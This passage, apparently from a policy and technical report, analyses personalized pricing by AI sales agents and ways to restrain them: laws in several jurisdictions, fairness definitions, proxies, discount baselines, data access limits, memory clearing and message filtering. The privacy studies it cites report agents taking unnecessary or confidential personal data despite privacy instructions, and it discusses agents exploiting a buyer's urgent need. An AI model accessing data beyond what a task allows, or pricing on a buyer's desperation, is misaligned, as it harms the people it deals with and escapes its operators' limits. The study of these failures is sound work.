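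| EU unfair practices directive | A serious misfortune known to the trader | Yes | No | The trader must know of it and use it |
| China, Article 24 | Personal information used in automated decisions | Yes | Individuals only | Effect: an unreasonable difference |

These rules give almost no protection to companies, such as the suppliers whose contracts Walmart's chatbot renegotiated. Even the van buyer could lose the protection of consumer law if they were a self-employed builder buying the van for work. The AI Act and China's Article 24 would still apply, because they protect individuals whether or not they are acting as consumers.

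The American pricing bans also protect only buyers. Levine described the New York City bill as covering anyone who "sells, leases, or rents" goods or services, so it would not cover an agent that bought vans cheaply from people who urgently needed cash. The AI Act and Article 24 are worded broadly enough to cover such an agent.

### Which rules would catch the van quote

Suppose the dealer is in New York City and the bill has taken effect. The agent is an algorithm, and it uses facts about an identifiable person (the breakdown and the Monday job) to raise the price from $9,000 to $10,800. If it also quotes another customer $9,000 for the same van, the case looks straightforward.

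But a used van is a single item, and if the stranded buyer is the only person who asks about it, nobody else has received a different price. The city could compare the quote with quotes for similar vans, or argue that the agent would have asked anyone else for $9,000. No court has decided whether a hypothetical price difference breaks the ban.

How the agent learned about the breakdown may also matter. The bill as introduced covered data "collected through surveillance technology", and EPIC (2026) asked the Council to delete those words. The summary of the final bill refers only to personal data. If the words had stayed in the bill, a dealer might have argued that a buyer who types "I start work on Monday" has volunteered the fact and that no technology collected it.

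Read literally, the ban might prohibit an agent from haggling. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, objects to a bill that defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked, even indirectly, to a consumer, device or household. A customer's counteroffer fits that definition. If an agent sells to one person at $9,400 and to another at $9,100 because the second held out longer, it has used information about each of them to set the price. The dealer would have to argue that the lower price was a genuine discount. Until a regulator settles the point, the safest agent for New York quotes one published price and applies published discounts.

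The maximum fine would also do little to deter overcharging on a sale as large as a van or a house. A dealer caught on every sale would pay at most $1,000 each time and keep $800 of the extra $1,800, assuming the city counts each sale as one violation and the buyer gets no refund. On a $5 overcharge for groceries, the same fine is 200 times the gain, so catching one case in 200 would remove the profit. The Partnership for New York City, a business group, called the potential liability "astronomical" for companies that set millions of individual prices a month, which is a fair description of the risk to a supermarket.

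Elsewhere the dealer faces few legal limits. Seattle's ban does not cover vans, and the bans in Maryland and New Jersey cover only groceries. In New York State, until a ban takes effect, the dealer may charge $10,800 as long as the agent displays the notice. The FTC could object if the agent claimed that everyone paid the same price, but would find it harder to show that the price itself was unfair. A dealer in the EU who sells at a distance must tell a consumer that the price is personalized, and may then charge it unless the buyer's situation is much worse than in the example.

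The dealer would face the greatest legal risk in China. The only reason for the higher price is the buyer's need, which the agent identified from personal information. Article 24 would apply even if the agent had never quoted anyone else a price for the van, provided the authorities accepted the usual $9,000 price as the comparison.

### Whether to ban the practice or disclose it

Supporters of a ban argue that people cannot protect themselves from personalized pricing because they cannot see it. The retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) that an online shopper sees one price and not what others are paying. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that consumers used to be "essentially anonymous" when a seller set its price, and that they lose this advantage when sellers size them up.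 Levine adds that personalized pricing rewards firms for collecting more data, which small businesses cannot afford to do. Levine also wanted a rule against using data collected for a discount programme to raise other customers' prices.

The evidence that sellers exploit desperation is weaker than the rhetoric suggests. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. Consumer Reports had nearly 400 people shop for the same groceries on Instacart at the same time and found price differences of up to 23 percent on some products. But the differences came from the company's pricing experiments and do not prove that personal data affected prices. Saunders thinks the practice is not yet widespread among mainstream retailers, though AI is making it easier to adopt.

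Opponents of a ban worry most about losing low prices. Kim quotes an Uber spokesperson who said New York City's bill would make it harder for small restaurants to reach customers, because Uber Eats lets them offer discounts based on searches and past orders. Council Speaker Julie Menin replied that the bill would not affect discounts. NetChoice objects that a ban on prices based "in whole or in part" on personal data has no safe harbour for prices that reflect delivery costs or regional demand, which may correlate with what a firm knows about a customer. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* reports that experts disagree about whether a ban saves shoppers money. A seller that has to charge everyone the same may raise the price for those who used to pay least.

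A disclosure rule avoids these drawbacks, and publicity can change what companies do. Instacart ended its price tests soon after Consumer Reports published a detailed investigation with figures for the price differences. The notice required in New York State, however, contains no figures.

Such a notice would be nearly useless to the van buyer. It would reveal that an algorithm had used personal data, but the buyer would still need a van by Monday and would not know that the usual price was $9,000. The notice might help a buyer with time to look elsewhere, but that buyer was never likely to pay $10,800. Supporters of a ban have the better argument here, at least for prices raised because of urgent need. A disclosure rule would be more useful if the seller also had to show the price it would quote without the personal data, because the van buyer could then use the $9,000 figure to bargain.

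## Writing the restriction: which information and which uses

A usable restriction has to list the facts it covers and the decisions they may not influence. If it allows discounts, it also has to state the price from which to measure them. Nobody can test an agent against an instruction such as "do not exploit the customer", because two engineers could disagree about whether the same price quote complies.

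### Sorting the facts

A seller may want the same fact about a buyer for different reasons. Those reasons are a better guide to what a restriction should bar than the fact's sensitivity.

| What the fact bears on | Examples from the van sale | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The cost or risk of serving this buyer | A delivery address 200 miles away; a past default, if the buyer wants to pay in instalments | May change the price by the added cost |
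| Performing the contract | The need to carry a wheelchair; the day the buyer needs the van | May change what the seller supplies and when |
| Only how much the seller could extract | The breakdown; the buyer's savings; the lack of other offers | May not raise the price |

When a fact has both acceptable and unacceptable uses, the restriction should bar only the unacceptable ones. For example, if a buyer needs a van for a job on Monday, the seller's agent may charge what Sunday delivery costs, but may not let the deadline affect the price of the van.

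A record of late payments is harder to restrict because both uses affect the price. Someone who has paid late is more likely to default, which costs the lender money. They may also have trouble finding another lender, which lets the current one charge more.

The CARD Act, an American law of 2009, did not separate the two. It largely stopped credit card companies from raising a borrower's interest rate because of information they learned after opening the account. In *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, Nelson (2025) found that about half of all borrowing accounts had such an increase each year before the Act, and almost none did afterwards. In Nelson's model of the market, average prices fell and borrowers gained overall at every level of credit score. But lenders could no longer charge risky borrowers more later, so they charged safe ones more from the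 start. Over 30 percent of the safest subprime borrowers were unwilling to pay the new prices. Nelson also finds that the gains depended on lenders' high margins, so the same rule could do harm in a market where competition had already reduced margins.

A narrower rule would let the record affect the price only by changing the expected loss. Suppose late payments raise the chance of default on a one-year loan from 5 to 8 percent, and the lender loses 60 percent of the balance in a default. The added cost is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 percent of the balance, so the rate could rise by at most about 1.8 percentage points. The rule's main weakness is that the lender has a reason to inflate the risk estimate.

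No formula can decide which uses are acceptable. The software in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) finds where a program relies on a stand-in for a protected fact, then leaves people to judge whether that is appropriate. For example, a rule might bar health information from credit decisions but allow income and expenses. These may correlate with health, but they directly affect the ability to repay.

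### Three definitions

Let *z* be the barred information, *x* everything else the agent receives, and *P* the terms it offers. The terms should include delivery charges, extras and payment dates as well as the price, or the agent could make up for a lower price through the other terms.

The simplest rule is *withholding*. The agent never receives *z*, so its terms depend on *x* alone:

P = P(x)

Under *non-interference*, the agent may hold the barred information, but changing it while everything else stays the same must never change the terms. For any two values z₁ and z₂, and for every x:

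P(z₁, x) = P(z₂, x)

*Equal terms across groups* is a condition on the results. Among people who cost the same to serve, those with the barred characteristic must face the same spread of prices as those without it. For every price p and every cost c:

Pr(P = p | c, z₁) = Pr(P = p | c, z₂)

Withholding a fact from an agent guarantees non-interference, since the agent cannot respond to something it does not have. Non-interference is also possible without withholding, which matters when a program needs the fact for another purpose. For example, the German government's payroll software takes an employee's religion as an input because Germany has a church tax. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Teuber and Beckert (2023) used an automatic code-analysis tool to show that religion had no influence on the ordinary wage tax in the versions from 2015 to 2023. The program has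 35 inputs, so testing every case was impossible.

A language model complicates the definition because it can give different answers to the same input. Teuber and Beckert handle this by counting a program's random choices as part of *x*, so that a comparison uses the same random draws on both sides. A tester who cannot control a commercial model's draws has to run each case many times and compare the spread of prices.

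Strict non-interference would rule out the late-payment rule above, since the record does change the rate. Teuber and Beckert offer a relaxed version called *restricted information flow*. The designer publishes a function R that sorts cases into classes, and the terms may differ only between classes:

if R(z₁, x) = R(z₂, x), then P(z₁, x) = P(z₂, x)

For the lender, R would be the band of expected loss. Two otherwise similar borrowers with different histories but the same expected loss would have to get the same rate. An auditor can then argue about whether the bands are justified without guessing how the lender uses the record.

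### How a proxy gets past non-interference

A *proxy* is a permitted fact that correlates with a barred one and can stand in for it. Suppose 200 people ask about vans, and one in ten is stranded like the buyer in the example. The restriction bars information about the breakdown but lets the agent know whether someone asked to pick up a van this weekend. A weekend handover costs the dealer nothing extra.

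| | Stranded | Not stranded |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for this weekend | 15 | 9 |
| Did not ask | 5 | 171 |

The agent quotes $10,800 to everyone who asked for this weekend and $9,000 to everyone else. This satisfies non-interference, because the breakdown doesn't affect the price once the weekend request is fixed. But the average quote is 0.75 × $10,800 + 0.25 × $9,000 = $10,350 for stranded buyers and $9,090 for the others. The two groups cost the same to serve, so this pricing falls far short of equal terms across groups.

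An agent trained on profit could find this rule without learning about a breakdown. In the weekend group, 62.5 percent are desperate, well above the roughly 36 percent at which asking $10,800 starts to pay. The other nine people in the group lose the chance to buy a van at a price they would accept.

Teuber and Beckert prove that non-interference guarantees equal results when the permitted facts are statistically independent of the barred one. When they are not, a designer can add a model of cause and effect. The test is then to work out what the buyer would have written if the old van had not broken down, and what price that message would have received. Such a model is difficult to build and defend for free-form conversation.

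Withholding the barred fact can make the results less equal. In an invented insurance example, Teuber and Beckert assume that a car's engine power depends on both the driver's gender and aggressiveness, but that only aggressiveness causes accidents. An insurer that saw only engine power would make a different decision for 36 percent of drivers if their gender were different. An insurer that also knew their gender could remove this difference by correcting for gender's effect on engine power. A designer who wants equal results may therefore have to let some part of the system hold the barred fact.

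When agents negotiate, a buyer's whole manner of shopping may be a proxy for their budget. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave AI shopping agents a description of a customer, such as a student or a keen audiophile, with no budget in it, and had them discuss headphones with an AI seller. Another AI model read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Its estimates rose by $1.00 for every extra dollar in the spending limit they had assigned to the description. After they removed references to the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations, the estimates still rose by 93 cents. When the agent was given a budget in dollars and told to keep it secret, the figure was 21 cents.

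The experiment used invented customers with invented limits, and a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every part, so a seller might learn less from real customers. It is still a strong reason not to define withholding as deleting particular words or database fields.

Datta and colleagues look for proxies inside the program. They count an intermediate calculation as proxy use if its association with the protected fact and its influence on the final decision both reach numerical thresholds. Under this definition, a system must "simulate ignorance" of the fact even if it could easily infer it. Their method needs access to the code and a cooperative operator. They tested it on decision trees, random forests and linear models, which are much easier to take apart than a language model.

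They also describe a way to hide a proxy from anyone who looks only at results. A shop uses purchase history to aim baby-product advertisements at pregnant customers, but also sends the advertisements to other people who hardly ever look at them. Pregnancy then no longer predicts who receives them, although the shop is still targeting pregnant customers.

### What equal prices across groups still allow

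The most profitable way to equalize prices works much like that trick. In *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, Strack and Yang (2025) consider a seller that has no competitors and knows exactly what each customer would pay. Among customers who cost the same to serve, the seller must give two groups the same distribution of prices. They show that it profits most by pairing each customer in one group with a customer in the other and choosing the most profitable single price for each pair.

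Suppose four people, two of them stranded, want identical vans, and the dealer would sell each van for anything above $8,000. The table shows the most profitable prices under four rules, assuming that people buy at any price up to their limit.

| Buyer | Limit | No restriction | Same price for all | Equal prices across groups | Equal prices and sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded, A | $11,000 | $11,000 | $9,400 | $11,000 | $9,600 |
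| Stranded, B | $9,400 | $9,400 | $9,400 | $9,400 | $8,200 |
| Not stranded, C | $9,600 | $9,600 | $9,400 | $9,400 | $9,600 |
| Not stranded, D | $8,200 | $8,200 | $9,400, no sale | $11,000, no sale | $8,200 |
| **Seller's total gain** | | $6,200 | $4,200 | $5,800 | $3,600 |

If prices must be equal across groups, each group gets one quote of $11,000 and one of $9,400. The dealer pairs A with D and quotes both $11,000, knowing that D will refuse. D's quote makes the groups' statistics equal, but A still pays the most A can bear.

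Strack and Yang prove that this pattern is general. The customers with the highest limits lose their whole gain, those with the lowest limits cannot buy, and only some in the middle keep any gain. The seller always gets more than half of the total possible gain. If one group has 40 percent more to gain from buying than the other, the seller's share is at least 77 percent. These figures assume that the seller knows the customers perfectly, but prices followed a similar pattern in an extension where the seller had only a rough idea of their limits.

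A stricter rule requires the two groups to have equal sales as well as equal prices, which prevents the dealer from using quotes it expects people to refuse. This rule helps the group with higher limits and hurts the other. Strack and Yang warn that it could harm a disadvantaged group whose limits are low because its members are poor. In the van example, the rule helps the stranded buyers because they have the higher limits. They gain a total of $2,600 (last column), compared with nothing under equal prices alone.

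Even so, equal terms across groups is a poor main rule for protecting someone in A's position, because it protects the average member of a group and can leave the most desperate member no better off. A restraint should bar the agent from using the buyer's limit or any evidence of it. The surest way to do that is to list the facts that may affect the price and exclude everything else, which, applied strictly, leads to the same price for all. Comparing groups is still a useful check, because a large gap like the one between $10,350 and $9,090 suggests that one of the permitted facts is acting as a proxy.

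### Discounts and surcharges

A softer rule would let the agent use barred information only to improve the buyer's terms. The agent could then offer $8,400 to someone who can pay at most $8,500, but could not charge the stranded buyer extra. If b(x) is a baseline price that does not depend on the barred information, a seller's agent must satisfy:

P(z, x) ≤ b(x)

For an agent that buys, the inequality is reversed.

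The rule is worthless if the seller can choose any baseline. The dealer can list the van at $10,800 and give a $1,800 discount to everyone who is not in a hurry. Every use of personal information then lowers a price, but the stranded buyer still pays $10,800. The dealer could also offer the discount to anyone with a quote from a competitor, which looks like ordinary haggling but excludes the same buyer.

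The baseline has to be a price that many customers pay. Asking the agent what it would charge without the information is unreliable, because the operator can train it to start high. A regulator could instead require that at least half of all sales take place at the baseline. A $10,800 list price would fail this test if only the one buyer in ten who is stranded paid it. A $9,000 list price with hardship discounts for a fifth of buyers would pass easily. A dealer who sells only a few vans a year would need an outside figure, such as a published valuation.

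Britain applies a rule of this kind to home and motor insurance. Insurers used to raise prices year after year for customers who were unlikely to switch. Since January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has barred them from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. The new-customer price is hard to inflate because an insurer that raises it loses new customers to competitors.

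The baseline moved, as the FCA had expected in *General Insurance Pricing*, where it also warned that insurers might charge more for add-ons and that some customers might lose access to insurance. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, found that average motor premiums rose by £111.14 for new customers and only £22.71 for existing ones. Inflation caused part of this. After allowing for such factors, they estimate that the package of reforms lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy. In home insurance, they found no significant effect on average prices, but the extra amount existing customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17.

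The British rule therefore reduced the penalty for loyalty without making insurance more expensive on average. But small firms reported one-off compliance costs averaging £5.0 million, against a forecast of £2.2 million. Firms with high costs may have been more willing to report them.

### What the restriction costs

Restricting information can prevent sales as well as overcharging. According to *Personalised Pricing* (2025), price discrimination can increase the total benefit to buyers and sellers only if it leads to many sales that would not otherwise happen, and sellers generally get more of the benefit as it becomes more precise. The $8,400 quote produces an extra sale, while the $10,800 quote does not. This is the main economic argument for limiting increases while allowing discounts.

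Personalized prices can also leave buyers as a whole better off. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, show how to use only prices and sales to calculate limits on buyers' gain or loss. Buyers must have gained if every new price is at or below the old single price, but if some prices rise and others fall, the result depends on the specific prices and sales.

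Suppose a seller with no production costs sells 100 units at $10, its most profitable single price. It then personalizes prices and sells 95 units at $8 and 30 at $14. At a single price of $8, it could have sold at most 125 units, because selling more would have earned it more than the original $1,000. The low-price group accounts for 95 of those, so at most 30 people in the high-price group would have bought even at $8. The other 70 of the original 100 buyers must therefore be in the low-price group. They save $2 each, or $140 in total, while the 30 in the high-price group pay $4 more each, or $120 in total. Buyers gain at least $20 overall, but the 30 who pay more may be the people with the most urgent need.

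The best field evidence on personalized pricing comes from *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022), which used pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a company that sells recruitment services to businesses, to predict the effect of fully personalized prices. Compared with the most profitable single price of $327, 63 percent of customers would pay less, but the total benefit to customers would fall by 25 percent because the rest would pay much more. With prices capped at $499, the loss would shrink to 2 percent, and the company would still earn over 8 percent more than with a single price. Even a ceiling well above the ordinary price can therefore prevent most of the harm without ending discounts.

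The people who paid more at ZipRecruiter were mostly larger employers with good benefits. On a ride-hailing platform, riders who would pay more to avoid waiting bore the cost. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, personalized prices there would leave 62.5 percent of riders better off but lower riders' total benefit by 2 to 3 percent. A high willingness to pay can reflect wealth or need, and overcharging a large employer is much easier to defend than overcharging a stranded rider.

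Barring only some facts about customers can leave them worse off than barring none. Dubé and Misra compared 62 combinations of customer data. Customers did worse under all of them than under a single price, and worse under some of the smaller combinations than under the full data. When the seller could use only the benefits that an employer offered its staff, customers were each almost $1 worse off than when it could also use the type of company and the number of jobs advertised. The extra facts apparently identified customers who needed a lower price. This is another reason to start from a short list of permitted facts instead of deleting sensitive ones one at a time.

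There is no general theoretical answer to how much data a seller should have. In *Good Data and Bad Data*, Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh (2025) found conditions, such as linear demand, under which any additional information harms customers, whatever the seller already knows. But when a seller can learn almost exactly what each person would pay, more information may help or harm them. An AI agent that reads a customer's messages may be able to learn nearly that much, so a designer cannot assume that removing any given fact makes customers better off.

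A restriction can also prevent exchanges that help both sides. Cosentino and colleagues' agents, for example, found better contracts when each knew the other's priorities. A restriction that only stops the agent using the information to set the price keeps most of this benefit, because the agent can still use what it knows to suggest a different van or delivery date.

Leaving buyers to hide the information themselves may not protect them, although it would avoid these drawbacks. Lin, Duan and Huang (2024), in *Learning From Social Interactions*, model buyers who avoid discussing a product with friends online so that a seller cannot tell how much they want it. The seller expects this and adjusts its prices, so the buyers can end up worse off than if they had behaved normally.

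For the van dealer, a ceiling based on real sales is probably the best compromise. It stops the $10,800 quote and still allows the $8,400 one. It could raise the ordinary price somewhat, since a dealer who can give discounts to people with little money has less reason to keep the list price low. That increase is modest when many buyers share it, whereas without the ceiling the stranded buyer would pay the whole extra $1,800. In credit or insurance, where a person's circumstances do change the cost of serving them, the same ceiling could shut out high-risk customers or make safe ones pay for them. The baseline there has to vary with documented risk.

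## Keeping the information away from the agent

The simplest restraint is to give the agent only the facts that are allowed to affect the terms. Operators can enforce this fairly reliably for databases, files, web searches and memory, because ordinary access controls limit what the agent can open. The conversation is harder to control. To negotiate, an agent has to read the other side's messages and offers, which reveal a good deal about how much that side would pay.

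### Listing and cutting the data sources

The operator needs a complete list of what the agent can reach. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) distinguish six kinds of data source in *Agents That Know Too Much*. The table applies them to the van dealer, and its last row adds buyers' own messages.

| Source | What it could reveal about the van buyer | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Income band, past purchases, late payments | Let the agent query the vans but not the customers |
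| Files | Notes from an earlier phone call | Allow only named files |
| Searchable document collections | An email about the breakdown | Include only product documents |
| Tools and outside services | Browsing history, data from brokers, social media posts | Remove them, or allow only searches about vans |
| Memory | How quickly the buyer gave in last time | Clear it after each deal |
| Messages from other agents and from buyers | The Monday job | Filter them |

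Files usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a customer's file can read all of it. Lahjouji and Colaco also warn that agents often have broader permissions than any single task requires.

Profile, browsing and broker data are the easiest to withhold from the agent, because a dealer can sell a van at the normal price without them. The agent could no longer suggest a model based on past purchases, or spot a buyer who needs the $8,400 price. The dealer might not lose much profit, since Lei's simulated sellers had buyers' details and still earned little more than random pricing would have. A dealer that had trained its agent to use such data would lose more.

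An agent without access to the customer file may still look the buyer up online, and a false name for the buyer is weak protection. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues (2026) showed that language-model agents can identify pseudonymous people from their online writing. The agent's search tool should therefore accept only queries about vans and prices. If the dealer needs to check for fraud, a separate system can run the check and send the agent only a pass or fail result.

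### Why instructions are not enough

Agents often look at accessible information even when told not to, though instructing them would be easier than restricting their access. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on ten models on 1,182 routine tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and customer support, using invented records. Every task could be completed without accessing unnecessary data. In one, the user asked for two laboratory results, and the agent could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which also contained a national identity number and a home address.

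All ten agents took data they did not need, in 7 to 52 percent of tasks depending on the model. Models that completed more tasks generally did so more often. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed 86 percent of its tasks and took unnecessary data in 21 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed about as many and took unnecessary data in 52 percent.

The researchers then added a privacy instruction for five of the models. Each model's unnecessary access fell, but by less than half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 48 to 36 percent and GPT-5.1's from 21 to 12 percent.

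Marking records as confidential was no more dependable. When the researchers questioned the agents afterwards, five of the ten revealed the sensitive fact more often in tasks with a confidentiality warning than in tasks without one, by at least 3 percentage points. Only three revealed it less often by at least that margin. The two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so the warnings may not have caused the increase, but they clearly did not keep the agents out of the records.

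*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents choose between sources that all give the same answer. To book a ride, for example, an agent needed to know the user's airport terminal. It could ask the user, check a public flight page or open the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details. The study used 55 such tasks, and each of five open models completed 3,300 runs under each condition.

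| Guidance to the agent | Runs in which it opened the confidential source |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Instruction to protect privacy and prefer the least intrusive source | 29% |
| Labels showing how intrusive each source is | 23% |
| Both | 15% |

The instruction alone had almost no effect. It worked much better when the agents could see which sources it applied to. With both measures, gpt-oss-120b opened the confidential source in only about 2 percent of runs. Without guidance, that model seemed the most careful of the five, opening the source in 10 percent of runs, but mainly because it tended to ask the user. When the user could not reply, its rate rose to 42 percent and the average across models rose to 45 percent. Telling the agents that a task was urgent made no difference.

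These figures may be too low for a sales agent. The agents in both experiments gained nothing by opening a confidential record, whereas a dealer's agent could earn $1,800 from one. But a current model might follow a privacy instruction more closely than the models tested. The newest commercial models in *PrivacyPeek* were about a year old by late 2026, and Biéchy and colleagues tested only open models.

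An access limit does not depend on how the model behaves. *PrivacyPeek* recommends tools that return only permitted fields, restricted views of records, and checks that run before each request. The limit must also cover any code the agent can write. The researchers made their tools the only way to reach the files, so an agent could not bypass them by writing a Python program.

The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what information each task requires. *PrivacyPeek* counted an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. The paper suggests that in a real business the process owner should decide what is necessary together with a privacy reviewer or other expert, and that people should decide the unclear cases. If they allow too little information, the agent will fail at ordinary requests, such as checking whether a warranty from an earlier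 purchase is still valid.

### Clearing memory between deals

An agent that remembers its customers can learn what to charge each one. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) simulates agents that compete on price and product features. An agent facing a returning customer receives the instruction "Recall your previous interactions". After each round, it writes down what it believes that customer values, and it can retrieve this note the next time they meet. A van dealer's agent with the same design might note that a buyer stopped haggling early.

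Deleting only the sensitive notes may not be enough. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested six memory systems on 288 invented cases in which a sensitive fact emerged only from combining several conversations. What the memories revealed depended more on how they connected than on which details they contained. For example, a van buyer might mention in March that the household lives on one income, and in June that the work is impossible without a van. Neither note alone suggests desperation, but together they suggest that a breakdown would be an emergency. Deleting everything about the buyer when the deal ends is safer.

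The buyer then has to explain their needs again on the next visit, and the agent may not know about a promise it made last month. The dealer can avoid the worst of these problems by keeping contracts and promises in an ordinary database and giving the agent only the entries that the current deal requires.

Dividing the memory into compartments would preserve more, but a note can lose its meaning when the agent sees it without related notes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that "she" has begun weekly therapy. Earlier notes show that she is the user's girlfriend, but an agent that saw only the compartment with the therapy note could not tell who she was.

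An operator also has to check that the deletion worked. *HEAMS* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory, lists Bemula, a test of whether memory systems forget specific information when a user asks them to.

### Filtering the messages

Even if the dealer has stored little about the buyer, the buyer's messages may contain barred facts, so a separate filter has to screen each message before the agent sees it. Suppose the buyer writes, "Mine died on Tuesday and I start a job on Monday. I need to carry ladders. Could you deliver on Sunday?" The filter might pass on only that the buyer needs to carry ladders and would like Sunday delivery.

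Even this version lets the agent infer that the customer is probably stranded, since most of the people who wanted a van that weekend in the earlier example were. The filter could hold back the delivery request until the agent has quoted a price, but then the agent might spend several messages agreeing a price for a van that the dealer cannot deliver in time.

How much a filter can remove without harming the service depends partly on the model. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025), researchers started with heavily censored versions of real requests and restored details step by step until the model's answer was good enough. With GPT-5, they could delete 86 percent of the sensitive details and replace another 9 percent with something vaguer. With the smallest model, they had to keep 70 percent unchanged. The method tries many versions of each request,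 so it shows what an ideal filter could achieve. A filter working during a live conversation will probably do worse.

Filters are best at removing explicit statements. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that they can remove the name of a city but are not very effective when a reader could work out the city from its landmarks. Language models are good at such inferences because they can combine weak clues from a whole text. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) develops one response, which is to remove every private clue that the request does not need.

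Counting deleted words is therefore a poor way to measure a filter. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* uses a better test, in which a language model tries to infer the writer's income, education, location and other attributes from the text before and after filtering. The van dealer could have a second model guess from the filtered messages which buyers are stranded. If its guesses are still much better than chance, the sales agent can probably infer which buyers are stranded too.

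### How manner gives the buyer away

In Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiment, removing the buyers' personal details from the conversations barely affected a model's estimates of their spending limits, because the way the AI buyers shopped still gave clues. An agent acting for a student questioned whether a better pair was worth another $40, while one acting for a serious audiophile asked technical questions and did not object to a price of $399.99. Alavi and Nozari use the term *role coherence* to mean that an agent that faithfully represents a particular kind of customer also behaves like one.

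They also tried removing the dollar amounts from the conversations. The model could no longer estimate the limits accurately, and put the audiophile's at $1,390 instead of $500. But on average it still ranked the six types of customer in the right order, which a seller could use to decide whom to charge more.

The estimates were less reliable for individual buyers. Three descriptions of a customer with a $300 limit produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. A seller that charged these estimates would lose two of the three sales.

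Alavi and Nozari suggest three defences but tested none of them. An intermediary could turn the customer's description into a generic request before it reaches the seller, the shopping agent could present a different personality each time, or a service could pool many buyers so that the seller cannot link a conversation to a person. All three would make the agent's help less personal, and the buyer's side would have to adopt them.

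A dealer that wanted to restrain its own agent could replace free conversation with a form on which buyers choose a van, a delivery date and a payment method. This would remove most of the clues in a buyer's manner, but the dealer would also lose the main advantage of using a language model to sell vans.

An agent can reveal information about its user without talking to anyone. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed users' questions and profiles from the web pages their agents visited, and existing defences barely reduced the leak.

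### How the offers reveal the limit

Encryption can protect a limit that a buyer's agent has stored, but the seller still has to see the offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a woman who will pay at most $3,000 for health insurance. Her agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40 percent of the first. If the pattern continues, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can guess her limit quite accurately.

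Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. The offer in round *t* followed this formula:

oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁)(t/T)^α

Here o₁ sets the starting point, θ is the limit, T is the number of rounds and α controls how fast the agent concedes. Three prediction programs trained on such negotiations estimated the limit to within about $300 in 82 to 83 percent of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed in about 10 percent of cases. Real bargainers are less regular than a formula, so their limits are probably harder to infer.

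The defence adds a random amount to each offer. The amount comes from a normal distribution whose spread, σₜ, shrinks as the deal gets closer:

σₜ = σ_max(1 − t/T)^β

A larger β makes the randomness fade sooner. If the result is above the buyer's limit, the program lowers it to the limit.

| | Without randomness | With randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits inferred correctly | 82–83% | 33–40% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 97.0% | 90.4% |
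| Agreed price as a share of the limit | 0.890 | 0.908 |

Reaching agreement also took about 43 percent longer. Rani counts the change in the last row as a small improvement, but with that change the insurance buyer would pay $2,724 instead of $2,670. When Rani let one of the prediction programs adapt to the randomness, its accuracy rose only from 32.5 to 34.1 percent.

The measured fall is more convincing than the accompanying proof. Rani shows that a version of the method satisfies *differential privacy*, which limits how much the buyer's secret can affect the chance of any particular pattern of offers. If M(θ) is the sequence of offers from a buyer with limit θ, then for any two limits θ and θ′ that are close enough together, and any set S of possible sequences:

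Pr[M(θ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(θ′) ∈ S] + δ

The guarantee is strong only when ε and δ are small. By Rani's formula, each round adds 1/σₜ to ε. The tested version had three rounds, the first two adding more than 4 each and the last adding 20. The total is above 28, so a pattern of offers could be more than a trillion times as likely under one limit as under another. Rani acknowledges that ε may be large and also relies on the experiments. The proof also assumes that the program caps offers at a public figure, but the tested version capped them at the private limit, which can itself reveal that limit.

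The simulated observer only watched the offers. A real seller could make offers designed to find the limit, compare several negotiations with the same buyer, or start with outside information about the buyer's budget. Rani notes that the protection is weaker in such cases.

The randomness has to come from the buyer's agent, so the dealer cannot use it to restrain its own agent. A filter cannot help much either, because an agent that never sees the buyer's offers cannot haggle. The dealer's only complete remedy is to set a price that does not depend on those offers, which means giving up haggling.

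### Training the buyer's agent to be discreet

Liu found that many buyers' agents reveal their client's limit in SovereignNegotiation-Bench's simulated negotiations. In one, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The customer's agent replied that its client would settle for $165 but would complain to the state unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider's scripted agent then held to $145. Agents less often revealed a client's deadline, eagerness or lack of alternatives, doing so in 0 to 13 percent of episodes, depending on the model.

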